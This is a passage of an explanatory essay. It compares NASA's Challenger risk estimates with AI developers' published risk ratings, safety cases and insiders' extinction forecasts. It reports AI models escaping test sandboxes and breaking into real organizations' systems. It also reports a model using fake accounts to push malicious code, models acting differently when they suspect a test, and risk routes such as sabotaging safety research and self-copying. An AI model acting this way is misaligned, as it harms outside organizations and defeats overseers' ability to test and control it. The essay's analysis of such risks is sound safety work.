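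The 10 percent is much harder to justify, and the result depends heavily on it. Someone who thought the risk would be only 1 in 1,000 even if the safety case were wrong would get a total of about 1 in 50,000. The formula therefore can't resolve a disagreement about how dangerous AI is by default, but it shows that people who think the default risk is high should not be reassured by a low figure from a single argument.

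One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is already extremely low, nearly any alternative estimate is higher. Their reasoning doesn't make every safety case useless, because a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example would fall to about 2 in 100,000. But the arguments have to be independent. If both assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests, they may fail together. Similarly, NASA had two O-rings in each booster joint, but the second was not a dependable backup.

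The same formula could have shown in 1985 that NASA's figure was weak. If someone was 90 percent confident in the managers' argument and would otherwise have used the record of about one failure in 25 solid-fuel rockets, they should have put the chance of a booster failing at about 1 in 250.

### Normalization of deviance at AI companies

Other writers are more interested in how an organization comes to accept danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) relies on Vaughan and doesn't use Feynman's estimates. It compares Challenger with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. It argues that the four mechanisms it identifies are all at work in AI companies.

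| Mechanism | Example from the accidents | Suggested parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Because of NASA's delayed launch schedule, engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe | Companies race one another, so a safety test that might delay a release becomes an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight with damaged O-rings made the next approval easier | Each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards |
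| Structural secrecy, or the loss of information between parts of an organization | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally and did not report them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the FAA was supposed to oversee | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

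*Organizational Risks*, a chapter of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, presents Challenger as proof that disasters happen even without competition, because the space race with the Soviet Union had largely ended by 1986. This seems to contradict the first row, but the two readings are compatible, since NASA had no urgent rival but did have a launch schedule to keep and a budget to defend. If both are right, an agreement among AI companies to stop racing would remove only one source of pressure.

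Writers on computer security have already applied the idea of false assurance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies let AI systems act on untrusted text because "it worked last time", and so confuse the absence of a successful attack with security. Past success is even weaker evidence here than it was for the O-rings, because an attacker deliberately looks for an input that will work, whereas Challenger's seals failed when the weather happened to be cold.

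Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove little. They point to safety researchers who have resigned in protest, repeated changes in companies' safety policies, and a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into an outside company's systems. But they write that "consistency is not proof", and that the resignations and policy changes would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster. They grant that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA was, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

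One proposed test could show whether AI companies are learning or whether deviance is becoming normal. Researchers would record whether each change to a company's safety policy made it stricter or looser, and compare the dates of the changes with those of safety findings and competitors' actions. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information and strengthen or refine the limits. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events and make the policies more permissive.

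The proposal is useful because the policies are public, but NASA's record suggests the results could be hard to interpret. In 1983, NASA waived the backup-seal requirement after new safety information emerged, and the waiver also suited the launch schedule. It was suspicious because the information showed greater danger and NASA responded by loosening the rule. Researchers could not see this from dates alone, so they would also have to judge whether the evidence justified each change.

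### The objection to focusing on extinction

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on many of the same accidents but reject the focus on extinction. They open with Feynman's O-ring demonstration and use Vaughan's work to explain why NASA overlooked a danger that some of its staff and contractors knew about. In their view, safety depends on a whole system of people, machines and incentives, and accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. They think talk of risk "from AI" treats the technology as a disaster in itself and distracts from how harm arises in systems already in use. They also accuse those most concerned about extinction of favoring narrow technical solutions and ignoring decades of research on accidents.

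One of their examples is a program that chose which patients should get extra medical care. Its developers measured medical need by each patient's past health costs. But Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this, and testing how accurately the program predicted costs would not have revealed it.

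Kroll and colleagues also criticize risk calculations, much as Feynman did. Organizations often multiply low failure probabilities for individual components, sometimes relying on the manufacturer's claims, and then ignore the risk because the result is so small. A safety case that relied only on tests of an AI model would have a similar weakness because it would leave out the people and equipment around the model.

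This is a good argument against a narrow method, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. Organizations that systematically underestimate their risks may underestimate the extreme ones too. Challenger can't settle how much attention extinction deserves, because everyone at NASA agreed that a shuttle could be lost, while people still dispute whether AI could destroy humanity.

Kroll and colleagues see value in safety cases if critics inside the organization have the independence, information and influence to challenge them. Simply appointing a critic is not enough, and they cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the group knew the disagreement was only an exercise.

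## Do AI developers' risk statements repeat NASA's error?

### What the developers publish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes the closest equivalent to NASA's estimates in periodic risk reports, where it rates the danger that its own models will contribute to a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it does something that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to.

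For misalignment, Anthropic assesses the risk that a model will use its access to an organization to tamper with that organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight routes that Anthropic considered. They include a model sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code to help future models, and copying itself to outside computers. The assessment leaves out honest mistakes and models that don't exist yet.

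Anthropic gives its ratings in words. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in April it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low "but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating but wrote that such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes".

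Behind the single word is a calculation without numbers. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds, and for each kind it multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that precautions fail to prevent

For misalignment it has already seen, Anthropic rates the chance as high and the other two quantities as low. For hidden misalignment that affects much of what a model does, it rates the chance as very low but thinks its precautions are only "somewhat likely" to work. The LessWrong essay found no rating for the harm.

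These words could describe a wide range of probabilities. If the chance of such hidden misalignment is 1 in 100, it would lead to catastrophe one time in ten if nobody intervened, and precautions would fail 40 percent of the time, then the risk is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 1 in 2,500. With the other two figures unchanged, taking "very low" to mean 1 in 20 gives a risk of 1 in 500, and taking it to mean 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 25,000.

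Most of the ratings also depend on one assumption, that current models can't do much harm in secret. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment without finding it, and counts this as evidence that there is none. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the assumption were wrong. Because these claims could fail together, they add less assurance than independent arguments would.

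OpenAI and Google have focused on what a model can do. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) reviewed five developers' safety policies, in versions from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's policy defined categories of dangerous capability to track, and Google DeepMind's defined levels of capability at which a model would need extra precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" abilities in cyberattacks. Such judgments are useful, but they don't give the probability of a catastrophe.

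In 2025, the MIRI essay objected that no major AI company had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. Collman and colleagues, also writing for MIRI, found that none of the five policies stated how much residual risk was acceptable or gave a method for assigning probabilities to it. Anthropic has since partly addressed this objection by stating the risk it believes remains, but only in words. OpenAI and Google use capability ratings, which are not estimates of residual risk.

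NASA's managers gave a number and still judged the risk badly. But Feynman could ask where 1 in 100,000 came from, and anyone could later compare it with the flight record. A rating of "low" is much harder to prove wrong. Collman and colleagues expect outsiders to dispute any figure a developer publishes, and consider that a reason to publish it. As a compromise, refineries round each risk to a power of ten, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. AI developers could define their verbal ratings in the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had to correct the summary of its document on Mythos 5, which gave the risk as "low" where the main text had "very low". Without a number or a definition, a reader could not have worked out which was right.

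### Insiders' forecasts

Some people at the same companies state much higher figures in public. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that two senior colleagues backed him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align AI far more capable than people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists his figure alongside others.

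| Person | Stated chance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead | Over 10% | Human extinction from AI within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction from AI |

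Hubinger's 10 percent and Anthropic's "low" could both be right because they are estimates of different risks. Anthropic's rating covers models it has already built, while Hubinger's forecast covers ten years of increasingly powerful models from every developer. Hubinger was also one of the two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report that called the risk from that year's models very low. NASA's engineers and managers, by contrast, were estimating the same event, the loss of a shuttle on one flight, so at least one group had to be wrong.

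The two kinds of estimate limit each other over time. If the industry produced 20 generations of models in a decade, each with the same independent risk, a total risk of 10 percent would mean about 1 in 190 per generation. If most of the danger comes from later generations, as people who make these forecasts tend to think, the risk from those would be much higher. If Hubinger is right, Anthropic should therefore expect its own risk ratings to rise, and they will be useful only if they rise before the dangerous model is running.

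Another difference is that at NASA the managers were the optimists. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Amodei's 25 percent fits this, although it refers to things going "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction. Feynman suggested that bad news had failed to reach the top of NASA, but that can't explain why AI companies keep building. Marks attributes this to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An executive who believes the danger is real and continues for those reasons is making a different choice from a NASA manager who believed the shuttle was safe.

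The high figures also lack the kind of record of past failures that supported the engineers' figures. The rocket record showed that NASA's figure was too low, but Hubinger's 10 percent is an informed judgment and can't show the same about Anthropic's rating.

Developers also have a problem that NASA did not, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

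XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, over whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognize tests. If they behave better because they recognize tests, the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

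### Reassurance and alarm as publicity

Feynman suspected that NASA had exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding. AI companies face accusations of both understating and overstating risk. According to Axios, Coxon wrote that many senior people at the companies use milder words with journalists "to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. Other critics think the alarming figures are marketing, meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that would protect the largest firms from competition. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share sale that was expected to value Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, and many readers took it as either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to frighten people.

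Coxon's evidence consists of private conversations that outsiders can't check, but there is a small public example of what he describes. In its April report, Anthropic said there was an achievable path to keeping risks low. A critic objected that many of the company's own staff did not believe such a path existed for much more powerful AI. Anthropic replied that it had meant only the faults already identified in Mythos Preview, and it has revised the sentence to make that clear. The marketing theory explains a vague warning better than it explains Hubinger's, because telling investors that the company has no plan for its central technical problem is unlikely to help it sell shares.

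The two accusations are compatible, though, because a company benefits if people believe that its future models will be immensely powerful and its current ones are safe enough to buy. High forecasts of future risk and low ratings of current risk together give that impression, whether or not anyone intends it. A company's frankness about future models is therefore weak evidence that it is equally frank about its current ones.

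### The 2026 test incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case among transcripts that its first search had missed.

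Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model had been working on a test from the same outside supplier. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

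Like the eroded O-rings, these failures stopped short of disaster. NASA had repeatedly treated such failures as proof of a safety margin. Anthropic raised its risk rating, giving the incidents as the reason, and gave the same reason when it rated its next model in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own security as well as the models, and describes changes the company had already made. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated.

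Anthropic has also downgraded its own February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In its August report, the company disclosed that filters against helping with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

Other details are less encouraging. Anthropic attributed the break-ins partly to two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in documents accompanying earlier models, and had kept releasing new models. NASA had likewise documented erosion for years before the accident. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, about five weeks after disclosing its own incident.

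The rating change was also modest. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument still led to "very low" for the eight routes, and the company raised its rating to "low" because it had become less certain. He points out that it had also rated the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment as "low", so an overall rating below "low" would have been inconsistent.

The most serious problem is the assumption that Anthropic would notice misbehavior. In the fourth break-in, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 entered a real organization's systems. The next month, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low without knowing about the break-in. It discovered the break-in seven months later, and began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

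The company then rated Mythos 5 in its August report before reviewing the transcripts of a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. In that test, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

Developers can use the incidents to measure how often a dangerous event happens. The first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet found three break-ins, or about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the models were told to hack and ran without their usual safeguards. But developers could publish such rates for each new model and see whether they fall.

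### Who checks the ratings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does most of the outside checking of Anthropic's reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who rely on a company's own account can test the company's reasoning more easily than its facts. They would not notice, for example, if transcripts were missing.

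METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the automation of AI research. Anthropic supplied extensive private data and could redact it, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace of progress.

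Anthropic had reworded that threshold, and another for biological weapons, since its previous risk report. NASA did something similar when it relaxed the running-time limit for cracked turbine blades, though Anthropic listed its changes openly. Mowshowitz accepts the new wording of the research threshold but worries that the biological weapons threshold is now too narrow, because it covers only AI's ability to replace scarce human experts. He would let companies loosen thresholds on good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a model is about to cross one.
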